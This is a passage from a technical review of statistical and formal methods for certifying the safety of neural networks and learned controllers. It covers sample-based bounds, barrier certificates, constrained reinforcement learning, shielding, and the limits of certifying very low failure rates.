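The penalty depends on the size of the compression set, a subset of the data from which the learning algorithm would have returned the same result. Suppose an engineer sets a limit for y at the largest of 1,000 sampled outputs. The sample with the largest output would have given the same limit by itself, so the compression set has size 1.

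Here is a simple version of the argument. Pick any k samples in advance and train on them alone. The other N − k samples are then a fresh test, and a result with a violation rate above ε passes all of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The engineer did not pick the k samples in advance, but there are only C(N, k) ways to choose them, so the chance that any choice misleads is at most

C(N, k) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

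Setting this equal to δ gives the bound. If k only becomes known after training, dividing δ by N makes the bound valid for every possible k. For 1,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁵, the certified violation rate is then 1.8% with k = 0, 4.7% with k = 5 and 7.0% with k = 10.

If the samples are independent, an engineer can then state with confidence 1 − δ that a new sample from the same distribution violates the learned result with probability at most ε. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses a more refined bound, which also depends on N, k and δ, and applies it to neural networks trained as barrier certificates.

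### One barrier certificate, checked by a solver and by samples

A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. It assigns a number V to every state, and in its simplest form it meets three conditions:

- V is at most 0 at every starting state.
- V is above 0 at every unsafe state.
- V never increases from one step to the next.

If V starts at or below 0, it can never rise above 0, so the system never becomes unsafe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that checking safety directly requires reasoning about every possible trajectory, while conditions like these concern one state at a time.

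The example network can serve as a barrier certificate for a simple system. Two tanks have water levels x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the system is unsafe if the levels differ by more than 0.9. The levels start at most 0.5 apart, and each minute a controller shrinks the difference by a fifth. Let V = y − 0.5, where y is the network's output |x₁ − x₂|. V is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0.4 in every unsafe state. It never increases, because each minute y becomes 0.8y, which is at most y.

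A solver checks the third condition by searching the whole square for a state from which y would rise, and it finds none. The first two conditions are just as easy to check. Together, the three conditions prove that the tanks never become unsafe from any permitted start, however long they run.

A tester could instead pick 3,000 permitted starts at random, simulate 100 minutes from each, and check whether V ever increases. If it never does, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one start in a thousand leads to an increase within 100 minutes.

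Suppose the controller has a bug. When the first tank is almost empty (x₁ below 0.00015), the controller leaves that tank unchanged and adds 0.1 to the second. The bug affects about one in 10,000 permitted starts. About 74% of testers with 3,000 runs would miss it, and their certificates would still be true, since one in 10,000 is less than one in 1,000. The solver would find a state such as (0, 0.3), from which the difference grows every minute and passes 0.9 in the seventh minute.

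The solver needs exact equations for the tanks and the controller, while the tester only needs to run the system. A failed solver check can also be a false alarm. If the system never reaches the state where V rises, it may still be safe even though V is a bad certificate.

Engineers often combine sampling with formal proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a candidate network on samples, then using an SMT solver and the full model to check that its conditions hold everywhere. When the solver finds a state that breaks a condition, engineers usually add that state to the training data and try again. Once the check succeeds, the conditions are proved for the full model, even though the network was trained on samples.

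The final check matters because a plausible function can be wrong. Wang and colleagues built one for a car on a race track using a standard formula that ignores limits on acceleration and turning. They compared it with a numerical solution on a grid of about 159 million points and found that its "safe" region included many states from which no permitted control could keep the car within its constraints. The car has only five state variables, and such grids are generally impractical for systems with more than six.

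Rickard and colleagues relied on samples alone. For each system, they drew 1,000 random trajectories, trained a small network on them, and computed a bound with δ = 10⁻⁵. They also computed a bound by checking whether each trajectory was safe, without a barrier certificate.

| System | Bound from the learned certificate | Time | Bound from checking trajectories directly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
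| Two variables, always safe | 5.2% | 7,924 s | 1.8% | 7 s |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 0.27 s | 1.8% | 2.3 s |
| Two variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.8% | 17,971 s | 4.2% | 3.2 s |

The direct check gave a tighter bound each time, so someone who only wants to know how often the system fails has little reason to learn a certificate. Still, engineers may be able to use a certificate to design controllers, which Rickard and colleagues plan to do. The bound for the third system is very loose, since only about 1.1% of new trajectories were unsafe. The eight-variable system was much easier than the two-variable ones, probably because its starting and unsafe states are easy to separate. The number of variables matters less here than the number of trajectories the algorithm has to put in the compression set.

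The first two systems are provably safe from every starting state, but no sample of 1,000 trajectories could reduce the bound to zero. Samples can support a claim about every state if there is also a known limit on how fast the relevant function changes. In the example network, y cannot change by more than the total change in the two inputs. At the centre of the square y is 0, and every other point is at most 0.5 away in each input, so a single run at the centre proves that y is at most 1.

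Nejati and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to certify barrier functions for all states, where δ bounds the chance that the random samples leave a gap. When Rickard and colleagues repeated the method on a two-variable model of an electric motor, it needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues' own method used 1,000 samples to certify a failure rate of at most 1% at the same confidence. Certifying all states takes exponentially more samples as the number of variables grows, so it quickly becomes impractical.

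### Bounding a probability without sampling error

The method of Boetius and colleagues avoids sampling by adding up probabilities over pieces of the input space. For the claim "y is at most 0.999" under the uniform distribution, three boxes are enough to get a good answer:

- x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 0.999, with probability 0.998001
- x₁ between 0.999 and 1, x₂ between 0.001 and 1, with probability 0.000999
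- x₁ between 0.001 and 0.999, x₂ between 0.999 and 1, with probability 0.000998

The inputs cannot differ by more than 0.999 in any of these boxes, so the claim fails with probability at most two in a million. This bound has no failure probability δ. Sampling would require about 1.5 million points with no violations to support the same bound at 95% confidence.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to inputs with a Gaussian distribution, using the term "probabilistic hulls" for the boxes. A bound-propagation tool sorts the boxes into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the network behaves safely, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The program then splits the most probable undecided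 box and repeats. It uses random samples to decide where to split, but bad samples can only slow it down, not make the bounds wrong.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLUs instead, as in ordinary branch and bound. Suppose we want to check whether y is at most 0.999 with probability at least 0.95. The triangle bounds only show that y is between 0 and 1, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. After a split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the network is linear in each half, and each half contributes exactly 0.4999995 to the probability. The total is 0.999999, which is above the required 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

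The reported networks are small:

| Method | Network | Inputs | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nine collision-avoidance networks, 6 layers of 50 nodes | 5 | Bounds 0.015 to 0.076 apart | 47 to 386 s |
| Li and colleagues | Rocket-landing controllers, 5 layers of 20 nodes | 9 | Bounds 0.08 to 0.65 apart | 13 to 34 s |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Digit classifier, 2 layers of 256 nodes | 784 | 100% of queries settled | 0.25 s on average |
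| Wang and Tsiotras | Digit classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 nodes | 784 | 57% settled | 65 s on average |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Photo classifier, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 33% settled | 85 s on average |

The results for the two methods are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues try to narrow the range between two bounds, while Wang and Tsiotras ask a yes-or-no question with a limit of 120 seconds. A verifier can often answer a yes-or-no question while its range is still wide. The rocket controllers finished sooner than the collision-avoidance networks partly because Li and colleagues let the program stop at a coarser level of detail. If the bounds are 0.65 apart, we know very little about how safe a controller is.

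Splitting the inputs works better when there are few of them. Wang and Tsiotras compared their method with that of Boetius and colleagues, which splits the inputs. On the five-input collision-avoidance networks from the 2025 verification competition, the input-splitting method settled 92% of queries and Wang and Tsiotras's settled 48%. On the sentence classifier with 30 inputs, the input-splitting method settled 42% and Wang and Tsiotras's settled more than 99%.

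Wang and Tsiotras's proofs assume that the program can compute the probability of each branch exactly. This is slow for Gaussian noise in hundreds of dimensions, so in their experiments they estimated those probabilities by random sampling, with more than 99.99% confidence in nearly all cases. The runs in the table therefore do have a δ, which weakens the case for using the method on these queries, because ordinary sampling can answer them too. By the zero-failure bound, 180 runs of the network without a violation are enough to show, with 99.99% confidence, that a constraint holds at least 95% of the time. Wang and Tsiotras themselves used a sampling tool to supply the correct answers when they tested their method on small networks.

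Li and colleagues' bounds have no sampling error, but sampling would give tighter bounds for most purposes. About 105,000 random runs are enough to estimate any probability to within a range 0.015 wide at 99.999% confidence, which is as narrow as their best result on the collision-avoidance networks. Exact methods would be most valuable for violation rates of one in a billion or less, where sampling takes billions of runs, but the gaps between the upper and lower bounds in these experiments are still millions of times too wide for rates that low.

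Both methods also need a formula for the input distribution, whereas a sampling method only needs a way to draw from it. These experiments used a Gaussian with a known mean and standard deviation, truncated where almost no probability remained. Real sensor noise may not fit that formula. Suppose a verifier proves that a network is safe whenever a single noisy reading is within four standard deviations of its mean. If the formula is right, the reading falls outside that range about once in 16,000 times. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the reading falls outside it about once in 22 times.

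## Constraints imposed during training and at run time

The methods described so far check whether a finished network meets a constraint. Developers can also build the constraint into training, or add a component that checks each action while the system runs. Training alone gives only an estimate of how well the network meets the constraint. A run-time check can guarantee that the system meets it at every step, provided that the component's model of the world is correct.

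### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. The rule it learns for picking actions is its policy, which is usually a neural network. A Markov decision process describes this setting with a set of states, a set of actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for undesirable events and a limit b. The task is to find the policy that solves

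maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

where the averages run over episodes (complete runs from start to finish). For example, He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, train a simulated wheeled robot to cross a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle costs 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode.

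A developer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the robot ignores it, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stay still. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty, λ, during training by solving

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − b)

The usual training loop repeats three steps:

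1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy's weights to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)), where Ĉ is the batch's average cost and η is a step size.

With a cost limit b = 0.1 and a step size η = 0.5, a batch with an average cost of 0.3 raises the penalty weight λ by 0.1. When the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and the policy can take more risks for more reward. Training therefore tends to bring the policy's cost up to the limit rather than keep it well below.

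### What an average limit allows

Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per episode. Policy A has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest, so its average is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Policy B has a cost of 1 in every tenth episode, which gives the same average. Both policies meet the limit, but if a cost of 1 is a scrape and a cost of 100 is a death, most people would not consider the two policies equally safe.

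Other kinds of constraint tell the two policies apart:

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average: mean cost of at most 0.1 | Met (0.1) | Met (0.1) |
| Chance: any cost in at most 1% of episodes | Met (0.1%) | Broken (10%) |
| Tail: mean cost of at most 5 over the worst 1% of episodes | Broken (10) | Met (1) |
| Every step: no cost at any step of any episode | Broken | Broken |

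A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur, regardless of their severity. The tail average, known as conditional value at risk, accounts for severity. He et al. limit this average for the worst 10% of episodes, but their update of λ uses the ordinary average plus an estimate of the 90th percentile. For policy A, this sum is only 0.1, while the average over its worst 10% of episodes is 1.

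Rare costs are also hard to detect during training. He et al. use 70 episodes per round. At that batch size, policy A's measured average cost would be exactly zero in about 93% of rounds, and λ would fall in each of those rounds.

The constraint that every step be safe does not fit the Lagrangian loop well. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that "every state in this run is safe" is not a sum over time steps, so the loop can only use a substitute that is such a sum. They instead require the whole run to stay safe with at least a chosen probability.

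### What training can establish

Suppose the loop ends with an average cost of 0.09 on its last batch. Those episodes helped shape the policy, so the figure is only an estimate until the developer tests the frozen policy on fresh data or proves the constraint.

There is also a theory of when constraints learned on training data carry over to new data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, consider a learner that minimises an average loss under two sorts of constraint: limits on averages, and pointwise limits that should hold for essentially every input. A class of functions is learnable in their sense if, for any ε and δ, enough samples let the learner find a function that meets three conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

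- Its average loss is within ε of the best possible under the constraints.
- It exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε.
- It meets each pointwise limit except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε.

When a learner has only samples, even a constraint meant to hold for every input becomes a limit on how often it is violated. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which is about pointwise constraints, builds on the same definition.

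Chamon and Ribeiro prove that any class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. The number of samples needed from each distribution is

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

where C is a constant and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 100 million samples times C. By comparison, the zero-failure bound needs only about 300 clean samples to certify a violation rate of 1% for one frozen network at 95% confidence.

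The theorem also assumes that the learner can solve the constrained problem on its training data. For a neural network, even finding weights that meet the constraints may be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore use a version of the Lagrangian loop that gives each training example under a pointwise constraint its own multiplier. They prove that this method comes close to the best solution if, among other things, the losses are convex and each round of training finds nearly the best weights.

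In one experiment, a small network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a constraint, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of predictions on the test set. With a pointwise limit on that change, the network was insensitive to gender for over 99% of the test set. The multipliers were largest for the training examples that made the constraint hardest to meet. People who were non-white, born outside the US or married were overrepresented among the fifth of examples with the largest multipliers.

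### A high-confidence test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on fresh data to chatbot training. In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on it. Chittepu and colleagues use one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. They require the average cost to be at most 0.

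The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train on the training set with the Lagrangian loop, under a deliberately stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Run the trained model on the m held-out prompts and compute U = mean cost + t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs. Return the model if U ≤ 0, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

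The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 when m is large. Suppose 4,000 held-out responses have a mean cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 4. Then U is −0.1 + 0.08 = −0.02 and the model passes. With a mean of −0.05, U would be 0.03 and the model would fail, even though its measured average is within the limit. The probability that the procedure returns a model that breaks the constraint is at most δ.

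To check this, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time. All 30 models passed the test, and none broke the constraint on a large separate dataset. By the zero-failure bound, this puts the failure rate below about 10% at 95% confidence. That only just supports the claim, and the resampled trials are not fully independent. Since every model passed, the experiment also provides little evidence of how reliably the test rejects models that break the constraint.

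In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model once for each of five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no final test, missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the average, so individual responses can still be harmful. In comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model scored 1% to 3% of the responses from the new method's models as harmful. The bound also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase prompts to get around the model's training.

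Another problem is that the cost model's training does not make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. The model learns which of two responses is more harmful, and its training depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF has extra terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out.

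### Checking a policy after training

A policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, so small errors can build up. Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise checks, which test whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given state, from multi-step checks, which follow whole trajectories. A policy can pass the step-wise check in every state it visits and still cause an accident later.

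He et al. check the policy one step at a time. For each state that the robot visited, a tool called POLAR runs polynomials with error intervals through the network to compute guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate that the policy could choose if each observation were off by up to 0.01. A program then takes the lowest, middle and highest value of both quantities, simulates the nine combinations for one control interval, and passes the state if none leads to a collision. The bounds are proved, but the simulations only sample the values within them, and He et al. say that the check does not prove that the moving robot is safe.

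They compared policies from several training methods:

| Training method | Constraint on cost | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | States that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| He and colleagues | Tail | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

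He and colleagues conclude that average cost is a poor measure of safety, because RCPO has the lowest cost but their own policy passes the check more often. But the difference in cost is small compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 1.5 for both methods). The pass rate is also an unreliable measure, since TD3 passes more often than RCPO but collides almost four times as often. When they moved their policy to a physical robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of episodes, while the pass rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%.

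Scale is another limit. The network's hidden layers have only 26 nodes so that POLAR's bounds stay tight enough, and the check takes about 2.5 seconds per state.

Ma and colleagues check whole trajectories of systems with unknown equations. They train a neural network to predict the next state, then use conformal prediction on 1,000 recorded trajectories to find how far the real system strays from the predictions. This gives a radius for each time step, and the real trajectory stays within all the radii with probability at least 1 − α. For a new starting state, the program predicts the trajectory and surrounds each predicted state with a region of the radius for that time step. The starting state passes if no region touches an unsafe state.

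If a fraction v of N random starts passes, their theorem bounds the probability that a whole run is safe from below by

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

They used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the bound is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. The 1,000 recorded trajectories alone could support a stronger claim, since if all of them were safe, the zero-failure bound would certify 99.7% at 95% confidence. However, the conformal method also identifies problematic starting states, and Ma and colleagues use an approximate version of it during training to steer the policy towards safer behaviour.

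The theorem assumes that the 90% holds separately for each starting state, while standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starts. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α avoids this assumption and gives almost the same number when nearly all starts pass.

On a pole-balancing task, the method gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while policies from the five other training methods had no useful guarantees beyond 20 steps. On simulated drones, two of the other methods also gave long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay more or less in place.

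### Shielding

A shield is a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues described shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield needs a model of how actions change the state, but it needs no information about the policy's network.

For example, a policy might control a cart heading for a wall. At each step, it can raise the speed by 1 metre per step, keep it, or lower it by 1, and the cart then moves at the new speed. A cart at speed v that brakes at every step travels another v(v − 1)/2 metres, so a state is safe if the wall is at least that far away. At 6 metres from the wall and speed 4, the cart can only just stop. If the policy chooses to keep the speed at 4, the shield brakes instead, because the cart would end up 2 metres from the wall and need 6 to stop. A shield that checked only the next position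 would allow the policy's choice, since the cart would not hit the wall until the step after.

For a model with finitely many states, a program can find the safe ones in general:

1. Start with every state that does not itself break the constraint.
2. Remove each state where no action is certain to keep the system inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

At run time, the shield allows an action only if every next state possible under the model is in the remaining set. Each state in that set has at least one such action, so the shield can always replace an action it blocks. If the system starts inside the set, it can never leave, whatever action the policy proposes.

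A shield guarantees the constraint at every step as long as the model includes every next state that can occur, the shield reads the current state correctly, and no action bypasses it. If the model omits the possibility that brakes fail on a wet floor, a cart can hit a wall even though the shield followed its rule.

In the cart example, braking is the fallback controller, a simple controller that takes over when the learned policy proposes something unsafe. Engineers can leave the learned policy unverified if they prove that the fallback works and that the shield always switches to it in time. This is a big advantage when the policy is too large for a verifier.

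Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events, which engineers write in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter an occupied conference room and must keep returning to two offices forever. Such a shield can enforce the conference-room rule because any violation happens at a definite moment, but it cannot enforce the office rule in the same way because the robot could still return later.

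Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small settings with discrete states. Building the safe set requires a model of everything relevant to the constraint, and nobody has such a model for an open-ended conversation.

### Shields with an uncertain model

When outcomes are random, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. A shield can then enforce a limit p on the probability that the system ever breaks the constraint. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this with a violation budget, which starts at p and tracks how much risk the policy may still take. It also allows for uncertainty in the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities.

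Before the system runs, a program computes β(s), an upper bound on the risk from each state s if the policy acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst in their ranges. At each step, the shield permits an action if it can assign every possible next state s′ a risk budget of at least β(s′) without the average of these budgets, under the worst-case probabilities, exceeding the current budget.

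Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 5% and considers a shortcut across a slippery patch. The risk is at least 20% if it slips and zero if it does not. If the chance of slipping is known to be 10%, the shortcut uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% and the shield allows it. If the chance is known only to lie between 5% and 30%, the worst case is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which is over budget. The robot may still choose at random, taking the shortcut with probability 5/6, as long as the alternative has no risk, because 5/6 of 6% is 5%.

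This works because a state that breaks the constraint has β = 1, so the system can only enter it with a budget of 1. The average budget never rises above p, so the system reaches such a state with probability at most p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the probability ranges by running a simulator repeatedly for each state and action and computing a confidence interval for the probability of each next state. All the intervals have to be right at once, so the researchers divide the permitted probability of error among them. A model with 100 states and 4 actions can have 40,000 transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% allows each interval an error probability of about one in a million. Samples also cannot show that an unseen transition is impossible. The method therefore requires advance knowledge of which transitions can occur, or of the smallest probability that any of them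 can have.

The result is a statistical certificate that, with 95% confidence over the samples, any policy that obeys the shield breaks the constraint with probability at most p. In tests on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples per state and action, these shields stayed within the limit. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded it when samples were few. The robust shields earned less reward with few samples, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the main evidence for the guarantee is the proof.

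The guarantee holds during and after training, regardless of how the policy chooses among the permitted actions. Developers can therefore retrain or replace the policy and keep the same shield, provided the environment's transition probabilities stay within their ranges.

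## Why a small bounded error can still be unsafe

A system can do harm even when a certificate correctly bounds its violation rate at one in a million. It may run so often that at least one violation becomes likely. Someone may search for the inputs that cause failures, the inputs may change after certification, or the system may be part of a larger system whose components' errors add up.

### Repetition

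Suppose each use breaks the constraint with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation in n uses is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At a certified violation rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one violation in a million independent uses is about 63%. Over a billion uses, the system would break the constraint about 1,000 times on average. The true rate may be lower than the certified one, but the certificate does not rule out these figures.

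A developer who wants a 95% chance of no violations in n uses needs a violation rate of at most 0.051/n. By the zero-failure bound, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 58n tests without a violation. For a million uses, that means about 58 million tests.

If the uses are not independent, the 63% chance of at least one violation could be as low as one in a million (when either every use fails or none does) or as high as 100% (when every set of a million uses contains exactly one failure). The expected number of violations per million uses is one whether or not the uses are independent.

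More use doesn't average out the confidence error δ. If a developer certifies a network at 95% confidence and installs it in 10,000 robots, and the certificate turns out to be false, it is false for all 10,000.

Repetition matters for language models even when the query stays the same, because they choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 plainly harmful ones. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses from it for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 64%, so a test with one response per request would have missed the difference between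 the two models.

Another model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes also add up over many responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one response to 63% of requests. But the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, gave a flagged response to only 18% of requests, and that includes any flagged by mistake. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on some models than on others, its errors explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

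### Selection

The violation rate applies to random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the example network, "y is at most 0.999" fails on one millionth of the square, so random draws take a million tries on average to find a violation. An attacker can instead search for inputs that raise the output, as verifiers do when they look for counterexamples. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), four moves that each change both inputs by 0.1 reach (1, 0). Even if the attacker tries all four diagonal directions before each move, the search takes fewer than twenty runs of the network, so the small size of the violating region gives almost no protection.

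An optimiser can have the same effect even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a program draws 1,000 random inputs and uses the one with the highest output. It breaks the limit about once in 1,000 uses instead of once in a million. With a million inputs per use, it breaks the limit 63% of the time. Any system that searches for the best-scoring option runs this risk if the options that break the constraint also tend to score well.

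Randomised smoothing avoids the problem within its certified radius, but a bound on the violation rate does not protect any region.

### Shift

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose 99% of the example network's inputs still come from the whole square, but 1% come from the tiny square of side 0.001 in the corner at (1, 0), where half of all inputs break the limit. The violation rate becomes about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the certified rate.

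In general, if a fraction η of inputs comes from somewhere new, the certificate only supports a bound of

(1 − η)ε + η

If 1% of inputs come from somewhere new (η = 1%), the bound on the overall error rate is just over 1%, however small the certified error rate ε is. To keep the bound at two in a million, a developer with a certificate for one in a million would have to know that at most about one input in a million comes from somewhere new. Checking that by sampling takes about 3 million inputs and a reliable way to recognise the new ones.

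Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

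### Composition

Most systems have several components, and their error bounds add up. If a task has 1,000 steps and each breaks its constraint with probability at most one in a million, the probability that at least one does is at most one in 1,000, whether or not the steps are independent. The chances that the certificates themselves are wrong also add up. If ten certificates each have 95% confidence, we can be only 50% confident that all ten are true, or 60% if their samples are independent.

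Engineers often hope to lower the failure rate by using redundant components, since independent failures rarely coincide. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through an example with three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version processes one input per second and fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

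Butler and Finelli say that if the versions do not fail independently, the system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Their upper figure counts every failure of any version. A majority vote fails only when at least two versions fail, which halves the upper figure to about 0.5%. That is still higher than the failure probability of a single version, about 0.36% per hour.

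Versions of a program written by different teams may still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Neural networks trained on the same data probably share many hard inputs too.

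In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such experiments can only detect shared failures that are fairly common. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and a shared failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no shared failures. A tester who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

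### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. To certify that rate at 95% confidence, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit. A system with that failure rate would run for an average of a billion hours, or 114,000 years, before its first failure.

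Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculate that the first failure would occur after an average of 10 billion hours of operation, which is 1.14 million years on one unit or 114 years on 10,000 units running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They assume that the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

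t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only about a one in a million chance of surviving the next billion. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the tester needs a billion hours without a failure. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system could accept less testing, but nearly all their confidence would have to come from those reasons. For example, to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the median time to failure is a million hours, the tester essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

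Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the common bugs show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6, from 289 to 1,054, while the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rate of another program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the ten-hour requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

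Systems that engineers can test much faster than they run in normal operation are an exception. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. If a system receives ten inputs a second in normal operation, testing it against the ten-hour requirement takes over a million years. If it receives one input an hour, testing takes 32 years, and at one a day, 16 months.

Modern hardware makes this exception more important for neural networks. If a network runs in a millisecond, 1,000 processors can test it on 3 billion inputs in under an hour. This certifies a violation rate of 10⁻⁹ per input, which may be enough for a system that runs rarely. A controller that receives ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input to fail less than once in a billion hours. Certifying that rate would take the same processors more than three years.

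In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap simulation has changed the limits of testing. But they warn that the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is correct then become larger sources of doubt. If that program misses one kind of failure, running more tests won't reveal it. They also correct readers who attribute a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

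Reliability requirements have become stricter. In 2011, the protection system planned for a British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B. The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the same standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate through such testing.

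### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

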